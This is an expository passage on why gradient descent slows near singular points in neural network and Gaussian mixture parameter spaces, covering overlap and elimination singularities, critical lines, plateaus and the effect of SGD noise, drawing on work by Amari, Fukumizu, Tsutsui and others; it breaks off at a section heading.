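# Why gradient descent slows near singular points in parameter space

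## What is a singular point in a model's parameter space?

In statistics and machine learning, a model is a family of functions or probability distributions, and its parameters are the numbers that pick out one member of the family. Usually a small change in the parameters gives a different member. At a singular point, or singularity, the parameters can shift in some direction without changing the model's behaviour, so no amount of data can determine the right position along that direction. Gaussian mixtures and nearly all neural networks have singular points. Gradient descent, the standard way of fitting these models, can become very slow near them.

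Training aims to minimize a loss $L(\theta)$, which measures how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ fits the data. For a network with numerical outputs, the loss is typically half the mean squared error. Gradient descent repeats the update $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number. As $\eta$ shrinks to zero, the steps merge into a smooth curve called the gradient flow, which obeys $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L(\theta)$. Both stop at critical points, where the gradient is zero. Some critical points are minima, and others are saddles, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The usual test uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If all its eigenvalues are positive, the point is a minimum, and if they have mixed signs, it is a saddle. If some eigenvalues are zero and the rest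 are positive, the test is inconclusive. Singularities produce critical points with zero eigenvalues.

A plateau is a long stretch of training in which the loss barely falls before it starts falling faster. During a plateau, training appears to have finished. Fukumizu and Amari (1999) note in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* that one can easily mistake a plateau for a local minimum.

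### A network with one hidden unit

The smallest network with a singularity has a single hidden unit, and Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006), in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, begin from it. With a single number $x$ as input, the output is

$$y = v\tanh(ax) + \varepsilon,$$

where $a$ is the input weight, $v$ is the output weight, $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1, and tanh is an S-shaped function that passes through zero at zero. If $v = 0$, the noiseless output is zero whatever $a$ is. If $a = 0$, it is zero whatever $v$ is. So in the plane with coordinates $v$ and $a$, every point on either axis stands for the same function, the one that is zero everywhere.

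The Fisher information matrix makes this precise. It measures how much the model's output distribution changes when the parameters change slightly, and its general definition is $F = \mathbb{E}[\nabla \log p\, \nabla \log p^{\mathsf T}]$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the data. With Gaussian noise of variance 1 this reduces to $F = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f\, \nabla f^{\mathsf T}]$, where $f$ is the noiseless output and the average runs over inputs. The one-unit network has two derivatives,

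$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial v} = \tanh(ax), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial a} = v\,x\,\mathrm{sech}^2(ax),$$

and so

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} \mathbb{E}[\tanh^2(ax)] & v\,\mathbb{E}[x\tanh(ax)\,\mathrm{sech}^2(ax)] \\ v\,\mathbb{E}[x\tanh(ax)\,\mathrm{sech}^2(ax)] & v^2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2\,\mathrm{sech}^4(ax)] \end{pmatrix}.$$

When $v = 0$, the second row and column of the matrix are zero. When $a = 0$, the first row and column are zero, because $\tanh 0 = 0$. In either case the rank drops from two to one, and at the origin it drops to zero. Away from the axes, the matrix has full rank if the inputs are varied enough.

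$F$ also approaches degeneracy gradually as $v$ or $a$ approaches zero. For inputs from a standard normal distribution and small $a$, the determinant of $F$ is approximately $\tfrac{8}{3}v^2a^6$, so halving $v$ divides it by 4 and halving $a$ divides it by 64. The power of $a$ is high because $\tanh(ax)$ is nearly $ax$ when $a$ is small, so the data constrain very little besides the product $va$.

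Singularity affects gradient descent because the gradient of the squared error is $-\mathbb{E}[(y-f)\nabla f]$. If $F$ sends some direction $n$ to zero, then $n \cdot \nabla f = 0$ for every input in the data, so the loss gradient has no component along $n$, whatever the targets $y$ are. In the one-unit network, the gradient in $a$ has a factor of $v$, so the steps in $a$ shrink in proportion to $v$ as $v$ approaches zero. Gradient descent does not stop at every singular point, however. At $v = 0$ with $a$ nonzero, the gradient in $v$ is generally not zero, so the next step moves off the axis. Both components vanish regardless of the data only at the origin.

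A setting is also not singular just because another setting gives the same behaviour. Since tanh is an odd function, $(v, a)$ and $(-v, -a)$ give the same output, but they are isolated points, and the Fisher matrix has full rank at each unless they lie on an axis. Similarly, swapping two hidden units in a larger network preserves the output but does not by itself create a singularity.

### How hidden units become redundant

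With several hidden units the function is a sum,

$$f(x) = \sum_i v_i\,\varphi(a_i \cdot x),$$

where $\varphi$ is the activation function (tanh, for instance) and $a_i$ is now a vector with one weight per input. This is a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer. A unit can become redundant by contributing nothing, usually because its output weight $v_i$ is zero, and then its input weights do not matter. The settings where this happens form the elimination singularity. A unit can also become redundant by copying another. If $a_1 = a_2$, the two units always produce the same signal and only the sum $v_1 + v_2$ affects the output. These settings form the overlap singularity.

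A network that adds two tanh units, both with input weight 0.5, computes $4\tanh(0.5x)$ whether its output weights are 3 and 1 or 10 and −6. At $x = 2$, both versions return 4 × 0.762, or about 3.05. How the total of 4 is split between the output weights matters once the input weights differ. If the second unit's input weight changes to 1, the output at $x = 2$ is 3.25 with output weights 3 and 1, and 1.83 with 10 and −6.

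It is convenient to describe such a pair by the sum of its output weights $w = v_1 + v_2$, the imbalance $z = (v_2 - v_1)/w$ and the separation $u = a_2 - a_1$. The splits (3, 1) and (10, −6) have $z = -0.5$ and $z = -4$. Overlap means $u = 0$, and elimination of one unit or the other means $z = 1$ or $z = -1$. For any one function that a single unit can compute, the matching two-unit settings therefore include a line ($u = 0$, any $z$) that runs through two walls ($z = \pm 1$, any $u$). Amari, Ozeki and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamics of Learning in MLP*, expand the output for small $u$ around the average input weight $\bar a = (v_1a_1 + v_2a_2)/w$:

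$$f(x) = w\,\varphi(\bar a\cdot x) + \frac{w}{8}(1 - z^2)\,\varphi''(\bar a \cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)^2 + O(|u|^3).$$

The first term is a single merged unit. To leading order, the pair differs from it by an amount proportional to $(1 - z^2)$ times the square of the separation, so halving the distance between the units removes three quarters of the difference.

A mixture of two Gaussians behaves in the same way, and the match is closer than an analogy. Let the density be $\pi\psi(x - \mu_1) + (1-\pi)\psi(x - \mu_2)$, where $\psi$ is the standard normal density and $\pi$ is the mixing weight. If the means coincide, $\pi$ has no effect. If $\pi$ is 0 or 1, one of the means has no effect. With the overall mean at zero and $u = \mu_2 - \mu_1$, Amari and colleagues obtain in their 2006 survey

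$$p(x) = \psi(x)\left[1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\pi(1-\pi)(x^2 - 1)\,u^2 + \dots\right].$$

Since $(x^2-1)\psi$ is the second derivative of $\psi$, this is the network formula with $w = 1$ and $z = 1 - 2\pi$.

*Numerical Analysis near Singularities in RBF Networks* (Guo, Wei and colleagues, 2018) reports that radial basis function networks, whose hidden units are Gaussian bumps with adjustable centres, have the same two singularities and no others. In these networks, a unit's centre takes the place of its input weights. The paper also cites work by the statistician Sumio Watanabe that adds hidden Markov models, Bayesian networks, Boltzmann machines and reduced-rank regression to the list of singular models. Deep networks are also singular, according to *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020).

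Overlap and elimination are the only kinds of singular point in one-hidden-layer tanh networks, if elimination includes the case of zero input weights and overlap includes exactly opposite ones. Fukumizu and Amari use a theorem of Héctor Sussmann's to show that these are the only settings at which a smaller network could compute the same function, and Fukumizu had proved that the Fisher matrix is singular at exactly those settings. *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* (Orhan and Pitkow, 2017) adds a third kind for deep networks, in which the outputs of several units become linearly dependent without any two being equal. Orhan and Pitkow say it occurs exactly only in linear networks and approximately in others. In networks that use the ReLU, the activation function that outputs $\max(0, s)$ for input $s$, doubling a unit's input weights and halving its output weight never changes the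 network's function, so the Fisher matrix is singular everywhere. The 2018 analysis by Amari and colleagues covers smooth S-shaped activation functions and explicitly excludes the ReLU.

### Where the target lies

Theorists often train one network, the student, on data generated by another, the teacher. A singularity's effect on training depends partly on where the teacher's function lies in the student's parameter space.

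Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, discuss two targets for a student with two tanh units and no constant terms. The first, which they take from Fukumizu and Amari, is $2\tanh(x) - \tanh(4x)$. It needs both units, so it lies at a regular point that the student can reach. The second is $2\tanh(x)$, which a single unit can compute. In this case the second unit is redundant, and the perfect solutions fill the singular line and walls described above.

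Real data rarely come from a function that the model can represent exactly, so analyses usually replace the target with its best approximation within the model and check whether that approximation is singular. It can be singular even when the target is complicated. For example, the two-tanh student can only produce odd functions, those with $f(-x) = -f(x)$. If the target is $\cos x$, which is even, and the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, the student's best approximation is zero everywhere. Every parameter setting that produces this output is singular.

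The redundant case is also idealised, because it assumes infinite or noiseless data. Maleknia and Sato proved that with a finite noisy sample, the parameter settings that reproduce the true function are almost surely not critical points of the training loss, so the student network goes on to fit the noise. They conjecture that a training trajectory lingers near a plateau, then near the true solutions, before settling at an overfitted one. If so, a singular target still affects the path of training even when training doesn't end there.

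Much of the recent interest in singularities concerns redundant parameters, because modern networks tend to have far more parameters than their tasks require. *Dead Directions* (2026) defines the singular set of an overparameterised network as the set of parameters that fit the true distribution exactly. The Fisher matrix loses rank along this set. Amari and his co-workers use a broader definition that includes any parameter setting where the matrix loses rank, whether or not it fits the true distribution.

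The wider usage is the right one for studying training speed, because training starts at more or less random weights and may have to pass singular points on the way to the target. A distant singularity doesn't matter in classical statistics because, given enough data, the estimate lands close to the true parameters, and the standard theory applies if the Fisher matrix has full rank there. In the one-unit network, suppose training starts at $v = a = 1$, which gives $\tanh(x)$, and the target is $-\tanh(x)$. Both endpoints are regular, but the product $va$ must change sign between them, so every continuous path crosses one of the axes, which make up the singular set.

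*Towards Modeling and Resolving Singular Parameter Spaces using Stratifolds* (Esser and Nielsen, 2021) studies a similar case, a three-dimensional Gaussian whose mean must lie on a double cone, at signed distance $\xi$ along the axis and angle $\theta$ around it. The Fisher matrix is diagonal with entries 2 and $\xi^2$, so it loses rank at the apex, where changing $\theta$ doesn't move the mean. When the parameters started on one cone and the target was on the other, the parameters got stuck at the apex.

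These toy models exaggerate the danger in that they offer no way around the singularity. In a larger network, two units overlap only if all their input weights agree. With a hundred inputs, a hundred pairs of weights must match at once, so a path not attracted to the overlap would almost never come near it. But gradient descent may be attracted to it. In their 2006 survey, Amari and colleagues compare the singular set to a black hole, which can pull in trajectories even when the target is a regular point far away.

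### How the subject arose

Statisticians encountered singular models well before anyone trained a neural network. In 1939, Harold Hotelling and Hermann Weyl noticed that tests on Gaussian mixtures did not behave as the general theory predicted. Textbooks long treated such cases as pathological and left them out.

Neural networks made singular points hard to avoid. In the 1990s, researchers who trained small networks often reported plateaus. Yoshida and Okada (2020) reproduce the effect in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network* by training a network with four hidden units on Iris, a small classic dataset of flower measurements. The plateaus are clear in the loss curves from 100 random starts. In 1993, Katsuyuki Hagiwara and colleagues found that the Akaike information criterion, a standard rule for choosing a model's size, failed to pick a sensible number of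 hidden units, and they traced the failure to singular structure. David Saad and Sara Solla derived plateaus in 1995 with methods from statistical physics.

Shun-ichi Amari's group at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, brought these ideas together. Amari had proposed gradient training for hidden units in 1967, and he later developed the geometric view of statistical models in which the Fisher matrix measures distance. At the end of the 1990s, he and Kenji Fukumizu showed that a critical point of a smaller network gives rise to a line of critical points in a larger one, and that one part of such a line can attract training trajectories while another repels them. *Geometrical Singularities in the Neuromanifold of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Amari, Park and Ozeki, 2001) described singularities as ubiquitous in such models.

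Later researchers have been more optimistic. Yoshida and Okada observe that plateaus seldom appear in recent practice. Their own runs on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, show none, though they suspect that some plateaus go unnoticed because they occur at low loss. In their 2018 review, Amari and colleagues argue that the attracting parts of the singular set vanish once a network has more than one output. Their simulations with two outputs still showed somewhat milder plateaus, which they attribute to ordinary saddles with very small eigenvalues.

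## When two hidden units become alike, are they trapped?

Two hidden units with the same input weights can be replaced by one. Under exact gradient flow they can stay merged permanently, even when the best solution needs both. Whether they do depends on how the units split their combined output weight and on a matrix computed from the error that remains with a single unit.

Fukumizu and Amari identified the trap. In *Dynamics of Learning near Singularities in Layered Networks* (2008), Haikun Wei and colleagues derived equations for how trajectories move around it. Amari and colleagues restated and extended these equations in 2018.

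### From a point to a line

Suppose the best one-unit network for some target is $w\varphi(a^*\cdot x)$, with $w$ not zero, and let $e = y - w\varphi(a^*\cdot x)$ be the error it leaves. Since it is the best, its loss gradient is zero, which means

$$\mathbb{E}[e\,\varphi(a^*\cdot x)] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[e\,\varphi'(a^*\cdot x)\,x] = 0.$$

Now copy the unit and divide $w$ between the copies as $v_1 + v_2$. The output stays the same, and so does $e$. The gradient of the two-unit loss is

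$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = -\mathbb{E}[e\,\varphi(a^*\cdot x)], \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} = -v_i\,\mathbb{E}[e\,\varphi'(a^*\cdot x)\,x].$$

Both averages are zero, so the two-unit network is at a critical point however $w$ is divided between the two units. A single critical point of the small network becomes a line of critical points in the larger one, called the critical line, with one point for each value of the imbalance $z$.

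In *Centre manifold analysis of plateau phenomena in learning of three-layer perceptron*, Tsutsui fitted a single tanh unit to Fukumizu and Amari's target $2\tanh(x) - \tanh(4x)$. For normally distributed inputs with standard deviation 2, the best fit was about $1.134\tanh(0.472x)$. Two units with input weight 0.472 are therefore at a critical point if their output weights sum to 1.134, such as 0.567 and 0.567, 1 and 0.134, or 3 and −1.866.

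The argument uses little beyond the chain rule, so it applies broadly. Fukumizu and Amari proved the result for any number of hidden units and any differentiable loss. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) extends it to networks of any width and depth with a convex loss.

Since the loss is constant along the line, the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue there. To find out whether trajectories approach the line or leave it, we have to look at the flow near it.

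### The flow beside the line

Near the line, the sum of output weights $w$ and the average input weight $\bar a$ determine what the merged unit computes. The loss is steep in these variables, so they quickly reach the values of the best single unit. The separation $u$ and the imbalance $z$ barely affect the output when $u$ is small, so they change slowly. In Tsutsui's simulations from 50 starting points near the line, the counterparts of $w$ and $\bar a$ converged well within the first 1,000 steps, while those of $u$ and $z$ drifted.

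Once the fast variables have settled, the small-$u$ expansion of the output turns the loss into

$$L \approx L^* - \tfrac12(1 - z^2)\,u^{\mathsf T}Hu, \qquad H = \frac{w}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\left[e\,\varphi''(a^*\cdot x)\,xx^{\mathsf T}\right],$$

where $L^*$ is the loss of the best single unit. Gradient flow on the slow variables is then

$$\dot u = 2(1 - z^2)Hu, \qquad \dot z = -\frac{z(z^2+3)}{w^2}\,u^{\mathsf T}Hu.$$

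The factor of 2 appears because $u$ is the difference of two weight vectors, and both move. The flow in $z$ is quadratic in $u$, so it is even slower than the flow in $u$ when the units are close.

The matrix $H$ has one row and one column per input coordinate. It measures how the remaining error correlates with the change in output that separating the units would produce. If both output weights have the sign of $w$, then $|z| < 1$, and separating the units adds a positive multiple of $w\varphi''(a^*\cdot x)(u\cdot x)^2$ to the output. If the output weights have opposite signs, then $|z| > 1$, and separating the units subtracts one. When $u^{\mathsf T}Hu$ is not zero, adding and subtracting this term have opposite effects on the loss, so separating the units along $u$ can lower the loss in one case but not in the other.

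In the example with target $2\tanh(x) - \tanh(4x)$, there is one input, so $H$ is a single number. Tsutsui's value for $H$, converted to the scaling used here, is about −0.0125. Two units whose output weights are both positive therefore draw together. But the true solution has output weights 2 and −1, so $z = \pm 3$. To reach it from two positive output weights, one weight has to change sign, and until it does, the units are pulled towards overlap.

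The pull is also weak. With $z = 0$, the separation shrinks at a rate of 0.025 per unit of time, so at Tsutsui's step size of 0.05 it halves about every 550 steps.

### Which parts of the line attract

A matrix is positive-definite if all its eigenvalues are positive and negative-definite if all are negative. Fukumizu and Amari's stability theorem follows from the signs of $H$'s eigenvalues, provided the best single unit is a strict minimum of the one-unit loss with a positive-definite Hessian.

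| Eigenvalues of $H$ | Line where $\lvert z\rvert < 1$ | Line where $\lvert z\rvert > 1$ | Drift of $\lvert z\rvert$ beside the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| All negative | Local minima, attracting | Saddles, repelling | Grows |
| All positive | Saddles, repelling | Local minima, attracting | Shrinks |
| Mixed signs | Saddles | Saddles | Depends on the direction of $u$ |

The proof uses the fact that, on the line, the output has zero first derivative in $u$ and in $z$, whatever the other parameters are. The Hessian therefore splits into a block for the smaller network, a block for $u$ equal to $-(1-z^2)H$, and a zero for $z$. The first block is positive-definite by assumption. If the $u$ block is too, the point is a minimum among all points with the same $z$. Its neighbours along the line have the same loss and are also minima among points with their own value of $z$, so the point is a local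 minimum of the full loss. The boundary points $z = \pm 1$ are saddles, because every neighbourhood of them includes some of the repelling part. Fukumizu and Amari's matrix has the opposite sign to $H$, so positive-definite and negative-definite are swapped in their condition.

Their result settled an open question by showing that multilayer perceptrons can have local minima at finite weights that are not global minima. They confirmed this numerically with two logistic units and 100 noisy data points. They placed the parameters at the point on the attracting segment where the output weights are equal, then evaluated the loss at a million random points nearby, all of which had a higher loss.

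However, the network computes the same function at every point on the line, and only the points on the attracting segment are local minima. From the repelling part, a small change in the parameters leads to a better function. A network stuck on the attracting segment could therefore improve if it first moved along the line, but the average gradient does not push it that way.

With one input, $H$ is a single number, so one part of the line attracts unless $H$ is zero. With more inputs, part of the line attracts only if all the eigenvalues of $H$ have the same sign. In a test with two inputs and three hidden units, Fukumizu and Amari found that $H$ often had eigenvalues of both signs, although it was definite for some samples and starting parameters.

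Amari and colleagues argue that the attracting segment with $|z| < 1$ is nonetheless common. Because the single unit is at a minimum, the matrix $\mathbb{E}[w^2\varphi'(a^*\cdot x)^2xx^{\mathsf T}] - 4H$ must be positive-definite. This rules out large positive eigenvalues of $H$ but doesn't limit negative ones. That is a reason to expect more negative eigenvalues than positive ones, but it is far from showing that all of them are negative. Even with many inputs, a single positive eigenvalue is enough to let the parameters escape the segment.

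### Caught or passing by

Suppose $H$ is negative-definite and a trajectory starts near the line with $|z| < 1$. The separation $u$ shrinks, which brings the trajectory towards the line, while $|z|$ grows, which brings it towards the exit at $|z| = 1$. The outcome depends on whether the trajectory reaches the line before it reaches the exit.

Dividing one flow equation by the other removes $H$ and time altogether:

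$$\frac{d}{dz}\left(\tfrac12|u|^2\right) = -\frac{2w^2(1-z^2)}{z(z^2+3)}.$$

Integrating this by partial fractions gives the trajectories that Wei and colleagues found,

$$\tfrac12|u|^2 = \frac{2w^2}{3}\log\frac{(z^2+3)^2}{|z|} + C,$$

where the constant $C$ differs from one trajectory to another. The curves have the same shape for every $H$. The matrix only determines how fast a trajectory moves along its curve and, if it is definite, in which direction.

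The logarithm is smallest at $|z| = 1$, where it equals $\log 16$. The value that separates the two outcomes is therefore

$$C^* = -\frac{2w^2}{3}\log 16 \approx -1.85\,w^2.$$

If $C$ is below $C^*$, the curve reaches $u = 0$ before it reaches $|z| = 1$, and the trajectory ends on the line. If $C$ is above $C^*$, the curve does not reach the line. The trajectory crosses $|z| = 1 $ while the units still differ, one output weight changes sign, and the units start to move apart.

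In terms of the starting point, the line captures a trajectory when

$$|u|^2 < \frac{4w^2}{3}\log\frac{(z^2+3)^2}{16|z|}.$$

For $w = 1$ and $z = 0.5$, the units merge if their separation is below about 0.61. The threshold falls to about 0.10 at $z = 0.9$, and close to the exit it is roughly $w(1 - |z|)$. At $z = 0$ there is no threshold, because two units with equal output weights have no drift in $z$. These results come from an expansion for small $u$, so the larger thresholds are only rough estimates.

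If $H$ is positive-definite, trajectories follow the same curves in the opposite direction. They start with output weights of opposite signs, and $|z|$ falls. They then either end on the outer part of the line or cross into $|z| < 1$, where the two units separate.

The derivation contains an approximation that Amari and colleagues acknowledge. It holds $w$ and $\bar a$ at the values for the best single unit, when in fact they shift slightly as $u$ and $z$ change. The proper treatment uses a centre manifold, a surface that trajectories reach exponentially fast and then follow slowly. Tsutsui showed that the coordinates of Wei and colleagues do not admit such a surface and that modified coordinates do, at least around the two exits. In the modified coordinates, the trajectories near an exit are hyperbolas, which in the present notation are

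$$|u|^2 = w^2(|z| - 1)^2 + \text{constant}.$$

Expanding the logarithmic formula around $|z| = 1$ gives the same curves, so the correction doesn't change their shape there. Near an exit, however, trajectories of Tsutsui's equations move along these curves at half the rate that the simpler equations predict. In a simulation of 20,000 steps with one input, the computed trajectories followed the hyperbolas closely.

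### Why the line is not an ordinary saddle

An ordinary saddle also has trajectories that end at it, but their starting points form a set with zero volume, so a random start has zero probability of being in that set. Other trajectories may come close to the saddle and slow down, but then they leave. The starting points of trajectories that end at the critical line fill a region of positive volume. The line still differs from an ordinary attractor, where every trajectory that starts close enough returns, because some trajectories that start arbitrarily close to the line escape, including all those that start beside its repelling part.

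Such a set is called a Milnor attractor, after John Milnor, whose 1985 definition Yoshida and Okada cite. The region of capture narrows to a point at each exit, so a small displacement that would not release a trajectory at $z = 0$ can release one at $z = 0.99$.

*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) analyses a contrasting case, a student with two ReLU units that trains only its input weights, so it has no imbalance $z$ and no line along which to drift. Gradient flow from almost every starting point converges to the teacher. A trajectory may pass a saddle, which it leaves fastest by moving the two units in opposite directions. The escape time is on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest component of the trajectory along the saddle's unstable directions. Making $\epsilon$ a thousand times smaller adds only a fixed amount to the delay.

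Passing an exit of the critical line takes far longer. Let $m$ be the smallest separation along the trajectory and let $s = w(|z| - 1)$. Tsutsui's equations then reduce to $\dot s = k(s^2 + m^2)$ with a constant $k$, so a complete passage takes time $\pi/(km)$, which is inversely proportional to $m$. In Tsutsui's example, $k$ is about 0.022, and a passage with a closest approach of 0.1 takes about 28,000 steps.

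### Two kinds of plateau

These two outcomes produce different plateaus. In an on-singularity plateau, the trajectory reaches the attracting part of the line. The loss settles at $L^*$, the loss of the best smaller network, and would stay there under exact gradient flow. In practice, training usually estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, which makes the parameters jitter. According to Fukumizu and Amari, this jitter makes $z$ wander randomly along the segment until it passes $\pm 1$, where the line becomes repelling and the loss drops.

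In a near-singularity plateau, $C$ is slightly above $C^*$. The trajectory passes close to the line, and the loss stays near $L^*$ while $|z|$ crosses 1, then falls. The trajectory can escape without noise. In simulations of radial basis function networks, plateaus on the singularity lasted roughly 2,000 steps and plateaus near it roughly 500. The ratio varies, because the first duration depends on the noise and the second on how close the trajectory comes to the singularity.

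Fukumizu and Amari trained a network with three tanh hidden units on 100 two-input examples, cycling through them one at a time. Another network of the same size generated the targets, so a perfect fit was possible. They started training close to a local minimum that they had constructed from the best two-unit network. The error barely moved for about 50,000 passes through the data, or 5 million single-example updates, and then fell steeply. Two of the units had moved close to the same input weights, and they separated abruptly when the error fell.

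Because the student started beside the trap, the experiment shows how long a trap can hold a student but not how often training would reach one. The results are consistent with a random walk but don't establish that one occurred. Sato, Tsutsui and Fujiwara (2020), in *Noise-induced degeneration in online learning*, found that strong fluctuations in the data can keep the student in the trap longer.

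The analysis also changes in the redundant case, where one unit can represent the target. The best single unit then leaves no systematic error, so $H$ is zero on the line, and the only force on $u$ comes from the error caused by the separation between the units. Amari and colleagues show that $\dot u$ is then of order $|u|^3$. If this is a restoring force, $|u|$ falls only as $t^{-1/2}$, and the remaining loss, which is proportional to $|u|^4$, falls as $t^{-2}$. Training then converges slowly to the right answer, whereas in the earlier cases it was delayed for a long time at a wrong one.

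### Finite data and the route past the optimum

Maleknia and Sato trained their two-unit student on the redundant target $2\tanh(x)$. They drew 100 inputs from a standard normal distribution and made two datasets, one with exact targets and one with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2 added to the targets. They then ran full-batch gradient descent for 2 million steps, so the updates had no minibatch noise.

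With both noisy and exact data, the trajectories first approached a singular region and the loss plateaued. They then moved to parameters that nearly reproduced the true function and changed slowly there. With noisy data, the training error stayed flat near the optimum while the parameters slowly moved to a solution that fit the noise. With exact data, the training error fell again. The early parts of the runs were almost identical, which indicates that the student learns the noise only late in training. All trajectories converged to the same solution.

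Maleknia and Sato list two sources of plateaus in their model, settings that output zero everywhere and settings that copy the best single unit. With exact data, the best single unit is the target itself, so those copies are already optimal. By their list, the early plateau must therefore come from the settings that output zero, not from the merged-pair trap that Fukumizu and Amari described.

Fukumizu and Amari treated the singular set as an obstacle on the way to a regular solution. Maleknia and Sato add a second slow stretch late in training. In the redundant case with noisy data, the optimal solutions form a slow region that the trajectory passes through, and stopping there would give a better model than continuing. Maleknia and Sato call this sequence a saddle-saddle-attractor scenario, although these solutions are not strictly saddles because they are not critical points of the noisy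 training loss.

They also state that, with high probability, all but a negligible set of starting points lead to the overfitted solution. Their proof shows only that the best-fitting solution is unique apart from swapping units and flipping signs. It doesn't show that gradient descent finds this solution, and Fukumizu and Amari's theorem gives a reason to doubt that it does so from almost every starting point. With one input, $H$ is a number, and noise in the data almost surely makes it nonzero. Part of the critical line then consists of local minima, which attract gradient descent from a set of starting points with positive volume. Depending on the noise sample, the paired units' output weights have either the same sign or opposite signs on that part of the line.

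The runs do not contradict the theorem, since they may all have started outside the captured region. When $H$ comes only from noise averaged over 100 examples, it is also small, so the pull towards the line is weak. The experiment shows only that none of these runs was captured.

### Beyond the neighbourhood of the line

The reduced flow describes only pairs of units that are already close, so it covers the elimination singularity only where that singularity meets the overlap line, at $z = \pm 1$. A unit can also have an output weight near zero when its input weights are very different from the other unit's. Its input weights then hardly move, as in the one-unit network, but its output weight keeps changing at the rate $\mathbb{E}[e\,\varphi(a_1\cdot x)]$. The trajectory therefore usually crosses the elimination singularity, and it slows down only if this average is small.

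When the input weights are close to $a^*$, the average is always small, of order $|u|^2$, because the conditions for the best single unit remove the lower-order terms. Elsewhere the average depends on the data, and there is no general formula like the one for the line. The lack of a formula matters because Guo and colleagues conclude from simulations of radial basis function networks that elimination singularities affect training more than overlap singularities, which mainly affect networks with few inputs.

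Fukumizu and Amari settled one special case, where a hidden unit's output weight and input weights are all zero, except possibly its constant term. This case gives another line of critical points, all of them saddles. Changing the unit's input weights leaves the loss the same but generally makes the gradient nonzero, so there are points with lower loss arbitrarily close to each saddle.

The same reasoning explains why the trap depends on having a single output. With several outputs, each hidden unit has a vector of output weights, and the best single unit has to balance the errors only in the combination given by its own vector, not for each output separately. If the two copies have output vectors that point in other directions but still sum to the original vector, the function stays the same, but the gradients for the two copies generally differ. Tsutsui states the resulting theorem that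 every point on the critical line is a saddle unless a certain matrix of errors is zero.

Two units can also grow more and more alike without ending on the critical line. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) describes channels along which the input weights of two units converge while their output weights diverge to plus and minus infinity. Take output weights $k$ and $w - k$, and let the first unit's input weights differ from the second's by $d/k$. As $k$ grows, the pair's output approaches

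$$w\,\varphi(a\cdot x) + (d\cdot x)\,\varphi'(a\cdot x).$$

A single unit cannot produce the second term, which is a linear function of the input multiplied by a gate. The merging pair therefore does more than the best smaller network, even though its input weights become identical in the limit. These channels run asymptotically parallel to the critical lines, and the loss decreases extremely slowly along them, so they can look like a plateau or a finished run on a training curve.

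## Does the noise in stochastic gradient descent free a trajectory or hold it?

According to Fukumizu and Amari, an on-singularity plateau ends when the random choice of examples in stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has moved the parameters along the critical line to a point where they can leave it. Tsutsui later gave the same explanation. The loss is flat along the line, so nothing seems to oppose this movement.

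However, the noise in SGD comes from the gradients of individual examples, which have no component along the line because moving along it doesn't change the output for any input.

### What one example does to a merged pair

For a single example with input $x$ and error $e$, the update is

$$\Delta v_i = \eta\, e\,\varphi(a_i\cdot x), \qquad \Delta a_i = \eta\, e\, v_i\,\varphi'(a_i\cdot x)\,x.$$

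If the two units have the same input weights $a$, both output weights change by the same amount. In terms of the sum $w$, the separation $u$ and the difference $v_2 - v_1 = zw$,

$$\Delta(v_2 - v_1) = 0, \qquad \Delta w = 2\eta\, e\,\varphi(a\cdot x), \qquad \Delta u = \eta\, e\, zw\,\varphi'(a\cdot x)\,x.$$

While the units overlap, $z$ can change only if $w$ does. In Tsutsui's example, the output weights sum to 1.134. If they are 0.134 and 1, their difference is 0.866, so $w$ would have to fall to 0.866 for $z$ to reach 1. Such a large fluctuation is unlikely because the loss is steep in $w$, and $z$ would return to its earlier value when $w$ recovered.

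The other route is through $u$. If the output weights differ, each example pushes the units apart a little, and once they are apart their output weights receive different updates. For small $u$ the change is

$$\Delta(v_2 - v_1) \approx \eta\, e\,\varphi'(a\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x).$$

If the output weights are equal, $\Delta u$ is zero as well. The units are then exact copies, and no sequence of examples can separate them, apart from rounding errors.

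This makes the walk slow. The loss pulls the input weights back towards their best values, which balances the random kicks at a typical separation of order $\sqrt\eta$. Each update therefore changes $v_2 - v_1$ by an amount of order $\eta^{3/2}$, with a sign that varies from example to example, so covering a fixed distance takes on the order of $1/\eta^3$ updates. Noise that acted directly along the line would need only on the order of $1/\eta^2$ updates, so halving the learning rate would multiply the number of updates by four instead of eight.

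The walk is also biased, and in the wrong direction. David Barrett and Benoit Dherin showed that gradient descent with finite steps behaves roughly like gradient flow on a loss with an added penalty on the size of the gradients. For updates on one example at a time, the penalty is $\eta/4$ times the average squared length of a single example's gradient. On the critical line that squared length is

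$$e^2\left[\,2\varphi(a\cdot x)^2 + \tfrac{w^2}{2}(1 + z^2)\,\varphi'(a\cdot x)^2|x|^2\right],$$

which is smallest at $z = 0$, the point of the attracting segment farthest from both exits. With one input, the difference between the output weights shrinks on average by a fraction $\tfrac12\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}[e^2\varphi'(ax)^2x^2]$ per update. In Tsutsui's example the expectation is about 0.0065, so with a step size of 0.05 the difference would halve in roughly 85,000 updates.

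Over $1/\eta^2$ updates, this bias moves $z$ by a fixed amount, while the random part moves it only by an amount of order $\sqrt\eta$. At small learning rates the bias therefore dominates, and a pair in the middle of the segment should become more alike rather than leave it. Escape is more plausible close to an exit or with large steps. Fukumizu and Amari's three-unit network escaped after about 5 million updates, so the trap need not be permanent, but the run does not show how the network escaped.

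### Noise-induced degeneration

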